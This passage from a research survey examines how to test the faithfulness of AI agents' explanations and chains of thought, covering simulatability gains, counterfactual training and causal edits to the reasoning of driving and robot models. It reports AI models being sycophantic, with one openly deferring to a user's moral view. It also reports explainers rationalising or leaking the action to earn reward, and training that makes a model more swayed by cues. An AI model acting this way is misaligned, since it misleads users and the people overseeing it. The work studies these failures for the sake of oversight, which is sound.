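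Yang and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. Suppose there are $n$ possible decisions, and the proxies' scores equal human scores plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma_r$. If the flow model starts from noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, they claim that its distance from the human scores is at most

$$\varepsilon + L\sqrt{n}\,|\sigma - \sigma_r|$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error in fitting the proxies and $L$ is often close to 1. The second term vanishes if $\sigma$ matches $\sigma_r$, whereas a method without the flow model keeps an error of $\sqrt{n}\,\sigma_r$.

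The proof doesn't work as written. One step treats the distance between the human scores and the noisy ones as zero, but the paper's lemma gives that distance as $\sqrt{n}\,\sigma_r$. With this term restored, the bound is no better than the one for methods without a flow model. The argument also assumes that the proxies' errors are random, but language models may well share biases, such as expecting every agent to act sensibly.

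The experiments are better evidence that the flow model helps, though perhaps not by removing noise. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers removed the layer that lets the model attend to the text (66.2% on SMAC, against 64.0% with no flow model). The flow model may help mainly because it also reads the text, and training has made it better at this than the proxies.

A reader trained this way could learn to predict the action from the situation and ignore the explanation. The researchers have some evidence against this. They took explanations that had led the proxies to infer the wrong decision and had another language model sort them into sound and unsound ones. The flow model picked the true decision for about 80% of the sound explanations but only about 5% of the unsound ones.

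### Rewarding predictions about changed questions

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a model's chain of thought when it helps a reader predict the model's answer to a different question. In their main experiments, the original question contains a cue, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one of the two options, and the second question omits only that cue. The reader therefore has to work out from the reasoning whether the cue swayed the model.

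The reader makes each prediction with and without the reasoning, the same comparison that Mayne and colleagues used. When the reasoning leads to a wrong prediction, a copy of the original model rewrites it to state the cue's influence openly, and tries up to ten times to produce a version that makes the reader right. Training then makes the good version more likely and the bad version less likely. Leaving out a small constant, the quantity to minimise is

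$$-R\log p(\text{good}) - 0.4\,R\log\left(1 - p(\text{bad})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model writes that reasoning and answer. The weight $R$ is 5 for cases in which the reasoning changed the reader's prediction from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

Cues sway only a minority of answers, so a reader who never suspected one would still have high accuracy. Hase and Potts instead use the *G-mean*, which combines the share of swayed answers that the reader catches with the share of unswayed answers that it correctly leaves alone:

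$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{share caught} \times \text{share correctly left alone}}$$

A reader who never suspects a cue scores zero.

Training gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, raised the G-mean by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions about logic, ethics and law, and by 35 points on MMLU. On the logic questions, the reader caught 87% of swayed answers, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. A reader that did not see the reasoning did not improve, so the gain came from what the model wrote. Telling a different model, Qwen3-235B, exactly how the test worked raised its G-mean by 11 points, compared with 36 for training.

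In one example, a user who had eaten her husband's doughnut asked whether this was morally unacceptable and said she thought it wasn't. The untrained model agreed with her and argued that it was a minor matter. The trained model argued that taking the doughnut was unacceptable, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and gave the same answer as the untrained model. The training makes the model's sycophancy visible in its explanation but doesn't reduce it.

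Results were much weaker for other kinds of change. When a language model wrote the changed questions, for example by reversing a question or asking it about something else, the reader's accuracy rose by about 2 points, and on MMLU it didn't rise at all. Gains were also small for cues against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's G-mean rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one, even though the model had learned its training examples perfectly.

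Another experiment suggests this is because a model can learn to report the influence of a cue that is present more easily than it can learn to anticipate every change a tester might make. Hase and Potts moved the cue to the changed question, so the model had to describe in advance how a cue would affect it. It had to guess which of six cues to discuss, and its reasoning didn't help the reader when it guessed wrong.

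### Rewarding rules that imply an action

Tec, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning*, generate the explanation before the action. At each step, a language model writes five candidate rules, a small trained network selects one, and the language model uses that rule to choose an action. The tasks are issuing heat warnings and allocating a limited number of monitoring devices to patients. One rule is to issue a warning above 105°F if at least three warnings remain for the season.

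The network learns from the results of the action and from a *rule reward*. A language model acting as a judge answers three yes-or-no questions, and the reward is the share of yes answers:

- Without seeing the action, is the rule enough to infer the best action?
- Does the rule say enough about why it applies to the current state?
- Given the action, is the rule compatible with it?

The judge always answered yes to the third question, so the answers could not be used to tell one rule from another. As with other explanations of a known action, finding that the rule fitted did not prove anything.

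When the researchers removed the rule reward in the heat-warning task, scores on the other two questions fell sharply, while the results of the warnings held steady. Training therefore changed the rules without obviously making the decisions worse. However, the judge only assesses whether the rule would be enough to infer the *best* action, which may not be the action the agent takes, and it never makes a forecast that anyone checks. A survey of 40 people found a preference for the system's explanations over those of an ordinary language-model agent, but preference measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

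### Arguing for a forecast

An explainer that isn't shown the action can't fit a reason to it, but it can still predict the action and fit a reason to that prediction.

Yang and colleagues' SMAC prompt encourages this by asking for an analysis "for the missing Action prediction". In one case, a unit had no enemies in view and went north. Before the reward training, the explainer predicted east and argued that this would realign the formation. After the training, it correctly predicted north and suggested that north might offer better cover or a better line of sight. But the states it received list units' positions, health and weapon readiness and nothing about cover, so the reason looks like a guess even though the prediction was right.

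The reward can't distinguish a true reason from a false one that usually leads to the same action. A decision tree that copies an agent's actions has the same problem. Yang and colleagues claim only "behavioral (functional) faithfulness", meaning that the explanation reproduces what the agent does. They don't test the explanations on changed states.

Their explainer also began by imitating explanations from o1-mini, an OpenAI model that had been told the decision and asked to justify that decision without revealing it. Without this stage, accuracy on SMAC fell from 76.4% to 45.7%.

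Testing on changed inputs guards against this more directly, because a false reason will eventually lead to a wrong prediction. Hase and Potts found that this worked well for cues that favour an option and poorly elsewhere. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a reward that doesn't depend on the reader's prediction. An explanation is rewarded for mentioning a factor if and only if changing that factor changed the model's decision. An explainer can't earn this reward by forecasting the decision, but the reward covers only the factors the experimenters thought of changing.

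To guard against unfaithful explanations, Tec and colleagues have the agent select its rule before it acts. But the language model also sees the state when it chooses the action, so it could ignore the rule and choose a sensible action from the state alone. A tester could check for this by substituting a different rule in the same state and seeing whether the action changes. Tec and colleagues don't report this test.

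### Writing the action into the text

An explainer can also earn the reward by naming the action it expects. Yang and colleagues hid the decision from the explainer partly because it could otherwise earn most of the reward by stating the decision. But an explainer that forecasts well can still write "the next action is north" and earn the reward whenever it is right.

The researchers did test how much their results depended on such statements, by masking every explicit mention of the decision before GPT-4o read the explanation. Accuracy fell by only 2.1 points on SMAC, 1.8 on MMLU and 3.6 on MathQA, so the explanations contained more than a bare answer. However, a calculation can still lead to an answer after the final number has been masked. The researchers also applied the masking only in the evaluation, so training still rewarded explanations for naming the action.

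In Hase and Potts' design, copying the original answer doesn't help when the changed question has a different answer. But the trained model can state both answers. In a legal example, Qwen3-235B wrote that it would answer A, then deferred to a professor who favoured B, which reveals its answer to the question without the professor's opinion. This is less worrying than ordinary leakage, because the experiment checks the model's claim about what it would do. Stating both works only when the model can tell what the tester will change.

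The rule reward offers weaker protection against rules that simply give away the action. "Always issue a warning" makes the action obvious, and only the question about the current state would count against it. Nobody has tested whether training can produce rules that satisfy the judge without guiding the decision.

### Making the agent easier to predict

When the explainer and the agent are the same model, training can raise the reward by changing the behaviour instead of the explanation. *Self-CTRL* gives the example of a model that refuses a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". An accurate statement of that policy would help an auditor, but the policy itself is undesirable.

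Hase and Potts faced a version of this problem. The model's reasoning can improve a reader's prediction only when the reader would be wrong without it, which usually means that a cue has swayed the model. Giving these cases extra weight therefore rewards the model for being influenced as well as for admitting the influence. A weight above 5 could increase the cues' influence, while a weight of 5 kept it roughly constant in the larger models. They also trained the model on its own answers to the questions without cues, to keep those answers stable.

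The model's behaviour still shifted in some of the experiments with questions written by a language model. On one set of ethics questions and on the legal questions, predictions improved because the model's answers became more consistent, while the reasoning helped prediction no more than before. A tester who measured only how accurate predictions were with the explanation would have credited the explanations with the improvement. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem because their explainer is separate from the agent, whose policy stays fixed.

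An explainer may also learn to write explanations that work only for one particular reader. Yang and colleagues guard against this by training with small proxy models and testing with GPT-4o and people. The choice of test reader matters, since Karvonen and colleagues' trained explanations helped weak forecasters but misled strong ones.

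## What the gap does and does not measure

Training an explainer to improve forecasts makes its explanations more faithful only if better forecasts are a sign of faithfulness. A prediction test produces three different gaps, and a large value means something different for each:

- *Forecast against action* is how often the blind forecast differs from what the agent does. It measures how predictable the agent is to this forecaster, and a tester could measure it for an agent that nobody has ever explained.
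- *Forecast against implied action* is how often the explanation leads a reader to expect something other than the forecast. It measures whether the explanation goes beyond what the state alone suggested. The true action plays no part in it, so an explanation can differ from the forecast and still be wrong.
- *Accuracy with against without the explanation* is the simulatability gain, which measures what the explanation adds for this forecaster.

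Suppose a forecaster predicts the delivery robot's action at 100 junctions and gets 60 right. Three explainers who know what the robot did then explain all 100 actions, and the forecaster predicts the same actions again, trusting whatever it reads.

| Explainer | Forecasts that were wrong | Explanations that imply a different action from the forecast | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats what the state suggests | 40 | 0 | 0 |
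| Fits a reason to the known action | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| States the robot's true rule | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The rationaliser and the truthful explainer get identical results, so the tester needs changed states to separate them.

### The gain for an ideal forecaster

Information theory gives an exact expression for the gain when the forecaster is perfect. Let $S$ be the state, $A$ the agent's action and $E$ the explanation. An ideal forecaster gives every action its true probability, which keeps its average surprise as low as possible. If it sees only the state, that average is the *conditional entropy* of the action:

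$$H(A \mid S) = \sum_s p(s) \sum_a p(a \mid s)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{p(a \mid s)}$$

$H(A \mid S, E)$ is the average surprise of an ideal forecaster who also sees the explanation. The expected improvement in the log score is the difference:

$$\text{expected gain} = H(A \mid S) - H(A \mid S, E)$$

This can't be negative, because an ideal forecaster ignores an explanation that doesn't help.

If the robot is deterministic and the forecaster knows its policy, then in every state one action has a probability of 1 and a surprise of $\log_2 1 = 0$, so $H(A \mid S) = 0$. $H(A \mid S, E)$ lies between 0 and $H(A \mid S)$, so it is also zero. The gain is therefore zero for any explanation, including a completely faithful one.

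If the robot instead charges on 70% of visits to a state and delivers on the other 30%, a forecaster who knows these rates still has an average surprise of 0.88 bits. Explanations that reveal which action the robot took reduce this surprise to zero. The average gain is then 0.88 bits, but the forecaster has learned only how each random choice came out and nothing new about the policy.

An explanation can reveal something about the policy only to a forecaster who doesn't already know it. The average is then taken over the policies the agent might have as well as over states. For example, a forecaster is unsure whether the robot's rule is to charge when the corridor is occupied or to charge when its battery is low. The battery is low and the corridor is clear, so the two rules give different actions. The robot follows the corridor rule and delivers. If the forecaster believes a true explanation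 of the rule, the surprise falls to zero, so the gain equals the surprise without the explanation.

| Probability the forecaster first gave to the corridor rule | Gain from the true explanation (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.32 |

The robot and the explanation are the same in every row, but the gain is largest for the forecaster who was most wrong about the robot.

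The same dependence shows up in experiments. When Mayne and colleagues separated their results by forecaster, explanations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 79.4% to 84.2%. Dividing each gain by the largest possible gain doesn't remove the difference, since explanations closed 34% of the gap to perfect accuracy for Qwen and 23% for Gemini.

The gain also depends on what the forecaster sees before it reads the explanation. In the main experiment, it saw the model's answer to the original question, and Qwen 3 0.6B's explanations had the lowest gain of all 18 models. In a variant with only the Qwen 3 models, the baseline forecaster saw just the new question, and Qwen 3 0.6B had the highest gain. This model gives the same answer to almost every question, which a forecaster can't guess in advance but can largely learn from seeing one answer. The change of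 baseline therefore raised the model's rank without any improvement in its explanations.

### Information that a limited observer can use

Unlike an ideal forecaster, a real one can't work out every consequence of what it knows. An engineer who has the robot's complete source code can't run it in her head, so being told "It wants to reach the charger before the noon rush" might help her a great deal in predicting what the robot will do. By the formula above, however, no explanation could help her, because the code already contains all the information she needs.

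Xu and colleagues (2020) developed a version of information theory for such observers in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They replace the ideal forecaster with a set $V$ of forecasters that the observer is capable of being, such as all decision trees of a certain size. Applied to explanations, the idea gives

$$H_V(A \mid S) = \min_{f \in V}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{f(A \mid S)}\right]$$

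$$\text{usable gain} = H_V(A \mid S) - H_V(A \mid S, E)$$

where $f(A \mid S)$ is the probability that forecaster $f$ gives to the action the agent takes. The first line is the lowest average surprise that anyone in the set can achieve from the state.

An encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but a reader without the key can't use it. Decrypting the message makes that information usable without adding any information in the ordinary sense. Similarly, rewording an explanation can change the gain even when the content stays roughly the same, as Hong and Roth found with feature attributions.

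Usable gain can't be negative, because Xu and colleagues require the set of forecasters to include some that ignore the extra information. Measured gains are sometimes negative, as they were for several models on Mayne and colleagues' moral dilemmas, because a tester measures one particular forecaster, which may rely on an explanation it would have done better to ignore.

### Forecasters that bypass the explanation

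A forecaster can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a useful explanation. Poché and colleagues looked for this in language-model forecasters. The agents in their study were text classifiers that identified, for example, the occupation of the person in a short biography or the emotion in a comment. Each forecaster read a description of the task and, in some versions, examples of the classifier's predictions with explanations. It then predicted how the classifier would label new texts, which came without explanations.

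The explanations were concepts extracted from the classifier's internal activations, lists of influential words, or written reasons. The classifier had labelled half of the new texts wrongly, so a forecaster that always gave the correct label would score 0.5.

With only the task description and the names of the categories, forecasters scored above 0.7 on several datasets. They had seen neither an explanation nor a single prediction by the classifier. Even if they matched all of its correct labels, they must also have matched at least 40% of its mistakes:

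$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.7$$

The forecaster and the classifier tended to make mistakes on the same texts, perhaps because those texts are ambiguous or mislabelled. A forecaster that shares an agent's errors will seem to understand the agent.

Adding explanations changed few forecasts. It mostly raised scores slightly for three of the four forecasters, but mostly lowered them for Llama 3.1 8B. On a set of film reviews, almost 100% of forecasts matched the correct label whatever the prompt contained, even though the classifier was wrong about half of those reviews. Explicitly telling the forecasters to simulate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

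The quality of the explanation sometimes made no difference to forecasters' scores. In a test with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the classifier's dentist category with words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another produced "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor", and marked them as counting against the category. Forecasters averaged 0.712 with either explanation.

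The usual remedy is to replace the category names with labels such as "Class_1", so that the forecaster can't simply solve the task itself. Poché and colleagues showed that an explanation can then score well just by revealing the names. Their dummy explanation only linked each label to its real name, for instance Class_0 to "surgeon", and contained no information about how the classifier decides. It scored higher than every real method of the same type, because the forecaster's main difficulty was now working out what the labels meant.

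Tests that use language models as forecasters can therefore underrate a good explanation when the task is familiar and overrate an empty one when the labels are hidden. Poché and colleagues recommend including many of the agent's errors, adding a dummy explanation as a baseline, and choosing tasks that the forecaster can't easily solve. In their study, explanations helped most clearly on a dataset of closely related emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the forecasters did worse without them.

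They caution that their results don't prove that the forecasters ignored the explanations, since the explanations may have contained little new information. All their forecasters had at most 15 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first. Larger forecasters did benefit from explanations in Mayne and colleagues' experiments, so not all forecasters ignore them.

### The limit set by random behaviour

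Randomness in a model's behaviour limits how well any forecaster can score, even one that makes full use of the explanation. To find this limit, Mayne and colleagues had two models answer each changed question many times. They then calculated the score of an imaginary forecaster that always predicts a model's most common answer to each question.

| Model | Measured NSG | Highest possible NSG |
|---|---|---|
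| Qwen 3 32B | 35.6% | 77.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34.9% | 91.0% |

Converted back to accuracy, the limits are about 94% for Qwen and 97% for Gemma. Forecasters who read the explanations were 81% accurate for both models, so randomness accounts for about a third of the wrong forecasts about Qwen and a seventh of those about Gemma. Qwen's explanations achieved 46% of what was possible and Gemma's 38%, although the measured scores make the two models look equally well explained.

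Mayne and colleagues conclude that randomness isn't the main cause of unfaithfulness in these models. That seems right, but the gap between the measured score and the limit doesn't measure unfaithfulness either. The imaginary forecaster knows every answer in advance, which is more than any short explanation of a single answer could tell a reader. Some of the gap also comes from forecasters that misread good explanations.

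A model that faithfully explained a random choice would say that it could have chosen differently. Mayne and colleagues report that they never saw a model do this.

### From better forecasts to faithful explanations

Someone who treats a simulatability gain as evidence of faithfulness is relying on an argument with four premises:

1. The forecaster predicts the agent better with the explanation than without it.
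2. The improvement comes from what the explanation says about how the agent decides.
3. What it says is true of the agent, and doesn't merely go along with the agent's actions in the tested states.
4. An account that fits the agent's actions in every state describes what produces them.

The test measures only the first. The second can fail through leakage, but also in less obvious ways. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, Wang and Wei (2026) gave language models exam questions together with reasoning that a model had written earlier, and damaged the reasoning in various ways. The results below are for 1,500 questions from one of their datasets.

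| Reasoning supplied | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9% |
| Complete | 84.2% |
| Sentences in random order | 83.5% |
| Three-word blocks in random order | 78.3% |
| Words in random order | 69.6% |

Scrambling every word made the argument impossible to follow but left 57% of the benefit. Removing sentences that stated an answer made little difference, so the models weren't just copying it. Wikipedia passages on the same subject gave almost no benefit, so mentioning the topic wasn't enough. The experiment doesn't measure simulatability, because the models had to find the correct answer rather than predict an agent's behaviour. But it does show that a language model can gain a lot from an explanation without using the explanation's reasoning. A tester could check for this by scrambling the explanation and measuring how much of the gain remains.

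The third premise fails when a false reason is correlated with the true one. Suppose the corridor is occupied at 50 of 100 junctions, and the battery is low at 45 of those and at 5 of the others. The robot charges whenever the corridor is occupied. A forecaster who doesn't know the rule gets 50 right by always predicting a delivery. A forecaster who believes the false explanation that the robot charges when its battery is low gets 90 right, a gain of 40 points. The false explanation gives the wrong forecast only at the ten junctions where the battery is low or the corridor is occupied, but not both, so the tester should look for those junctions. In some of the reinforcement-learning experiments, forecasters also made correct predictions from a wrong idea of the agent's strategy.

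Testing every possible state would settle the third premise but not the fourth. Two delivery robots could behave identically in every state yet choose their actions differently. One looks up its action in a table, which lists "charge" for an occupied corridor and "deliver" for a clear one. The other is a planner that estimates how long each option would take and picks the quickest, which is charging whenever the corridor is occupied. The explanation "It charged because it worked out that waiting would take longer" is true only of the planner, but it leads to the same forecasts for both robots, so it gets the same score. An engineer could tell the robots apart by examining their internals. If she doubles the planner's estimate of the charging time, the planner may stop choosing to charge, while the table contains no estimate to change.

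Jacovi and Goldberg observed that many tests of faithfulness assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. The two robots are a counterexample. Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. A customer who wants to know when the parcel will arrive can treat the robots as the same. Yang and colleagues claimed only this functional kind of faithfulness for their explainer. An engineer who is about to install a slower charger and update the robots' time estimates needs to know which robot she has.

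An explanation can also be faithful and produce no gain in prediction. A warehouse worker who has watched the robot for a year already knows that it turns back from occupied corridors, so the true explanation "It charged because another robot was in the corridor" doesn't change her forecasts. "It charged because its planner gave charging the highest score" may also be true, but it doesn't help anyone predict when the robot will charge again.

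### Overwriting the reasoning

Causal tests address the fourth premise by changing something inside the process and observing how the agent acts. They suit agents that write their reasoning before acting, because the tester can edit the text before the agent acts. *Vision-language-action models*, for example, take camera images and an instruction, often write a chain of thought, and then produce movements for a car or a robot arm.

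Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, define what a driving model would have to do to pass such a test. Its reasoning has steps $z_1$ to $z_K$, which describe the scene, justify a manoeuvre and name it. If the tester overwrites the named manoeuvre, changing "keep lane" to "turn right", the car's planned path must turn right. In general, when the tester replaces step $k$ with $z_k'$,

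$$p(a \mid do(z_k = z_k'),\, o,\, z_{<k}) = \mathbb{E}\left[p(a \mid z_K)\right]$$

Here $o$ is the camera view, $z_{<k}$ the earlier steps, and $do$ marks a change imposed from outside. The right side averages over the ways the model might continue from the new step. The camera view doesn't appear there, so the condition lets it affect the action only through the written reasoning. That is stricter than most uses require. "Turn right" doesn't specify how sharply, and a sensible driver would look at the road to decide. A more practical requirement is that the action follow the text in whatever respect the text describes.

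*Project Ariadne* (2026) sets out the same kind of test for language-model agents in general. The tester replaces one of the agent's steps with a statement that contradicts it, lets the agent write the remaining steps, and compares the new answer with the old one. An agent with a random policy might give a different answer anyway, so the tester should also rerun the agent from the same point without changing the step.

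In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of experiment on DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a robot arm. They replaced its reasoning in 100 simulated tasks. One edit reversed statements about whether the arm was holding the object, and another reversed the intended action, such as changing "grasp" to "release".

| Reasoning given to the arm | Tasks completed | Gripper commands that changed |
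|---|---|---|
| Its own | 86% | |
| Accurate reasoning | 89% | 19.1% |
| Holding or not holding reversed | 87% | 26.7% |
| Intended action reversed | 91% | 18.8% |
| Gibberish | 90% | 22.2% |
| None | 91% | 18.6% |

If the arm had followed its reasoning, it would have failed most tasks when that reasoning was changed to call for releasing objects it needed to grasp. Instead, its success rate was at least as high as before, though with 100 tasks the experiment could have missed a true difference of up to about 10 points. The text did affect the gripper, but reversing the intended action changed the gripper's commands less often than replacing the text with gibberish did. The direction of the change shows that the arm wasn't following what the words meant. A tester who checked only whether the action changed would have missed this and concluded that the arm used its reasoning.

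Causal tests of driving models have given conflicting results. In one scene tested by Karnik and colleagues, the car was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow, but the model, Alpamayo 1.5, generated reasoning that the light was green and the car should accelerate. When they substituted reasoning that identified the arrow and called for a stop, the model planned for the car to slow down. The planned path's average distance from the path actually driven fell from 8.83 metres to 2.02. But *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports that, in a different scene, replacing the same model's reasoning with contradictory reasoning did not change its planned path.

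Single scenes can't settle this, because a model may rely on its reasoning only where the image leaves it unsure. Karnik and colleagues used software on 300 difficult driving clips to nudge the model's wording towards reasoning that was likely to be correct. Statements about braking rose from 2,701 to 6,066, and the total loss of speed that followed them nearly tripled. The share of clips with a collision fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. The reasoning evidently influences this model in some situations. In Okcu and colleagues' maze, the agent likewise mostly followed reasoning transplanted from another decision.

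### What each kind of test misses

A prediction test can't detect an agent that writes accurate reasoning but decides some other way. Foutter and colleagues consider causal tests impractical to train on directly, so they trained a driving model on consistency instead, checking that the scene, the reasoning and the planned path all agreed. They accept that a model could pass every check even if its reasoning played no part in the decision.

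The comparison of training rewards also suggests that reasoning can be predictive or consistent without being both. A language model, Gemini, judged the results on about 20,000 driving scenes.

| Training reward | Fully consistent cases |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.7% |
| Accurate path | 43.4% |
| Reasoning that predicts the final answer | 25.0% |
| Effect of swapping in other reasoning | 43.9% |
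| Consistency | 61.4% |

Rewarding reasoning that predicted the answer left consistency slightly lower than at the start. A reward based on a causal test did no better than rewarding good driving alone. The top score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the critic that supplied the consistency reward had learned from Gemini's judgements, and Gemini was also the judge.

Overwriting an agent's reasoning shows whether the agent uses the text, but a report can be true even if the agent doesn't use it. Suppose a car brakes as soon as a fallen tree appears in the image, and its reasoning accurately reports the tree. If the tester changes that reasoning to "The road is clear", the car will still brake, so it fails the test. Explanations written after the action can't pass, because they come too late to influence it.

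In such cases the tester can remove the tree instead, just as the engineers changed the robot's battery reading. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) uses both approaches. It edits the reasoning and checks the planned path, and separately removes an object from the camera image and checks whether the reasoning and the path change together.

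Foutter and colleagues did the reverse, adding hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 real scenes. Alpamayo 1.5 mentioned the hazard appropriately in 16.9% of cases and planned a suitable path in 15.4%, but did both, with the path following from the reasoning, in only 4.6%, or about three scenes. Their consistency-trained model did so in 7.6%, or about five scenes. Its path responded to the hazard in 31.8% of cases and its reasoning in only 18.2%, so it often avoided a hazard that its reasoning hadn't dealt with properly.

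Prediction tests also catch failures that overwriting misses. An agent might learn to write "left" when it is about to go right. Editing the word would reliably change its action, so the text has a causal role, but anyone who read it literally would predict the wrong turn. The robot arm has a milder version of this fault. After it stated an intention to grasp or release something, its gripper moved as stated 9.0% of the time and the opposite way 14.9% of the time. In the other cases it hardly moved, perhaps because some of the intentions were for later. A forecaster who relied on these stated intentions would soon discover the problem without editing anything.

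Omissions are also easier to find by testing predictions than by overwriting steps in the reasoning. If a tester overwrites a step and the action changes, the result shows that the step mattered, but not what the reasoning left out. Swapping the positions of the men and women exposed GPT-5.2's failure to mention the pedestrians' sex. Overwriting the principle it did state might well have changed its choice and made the explanation look sound.
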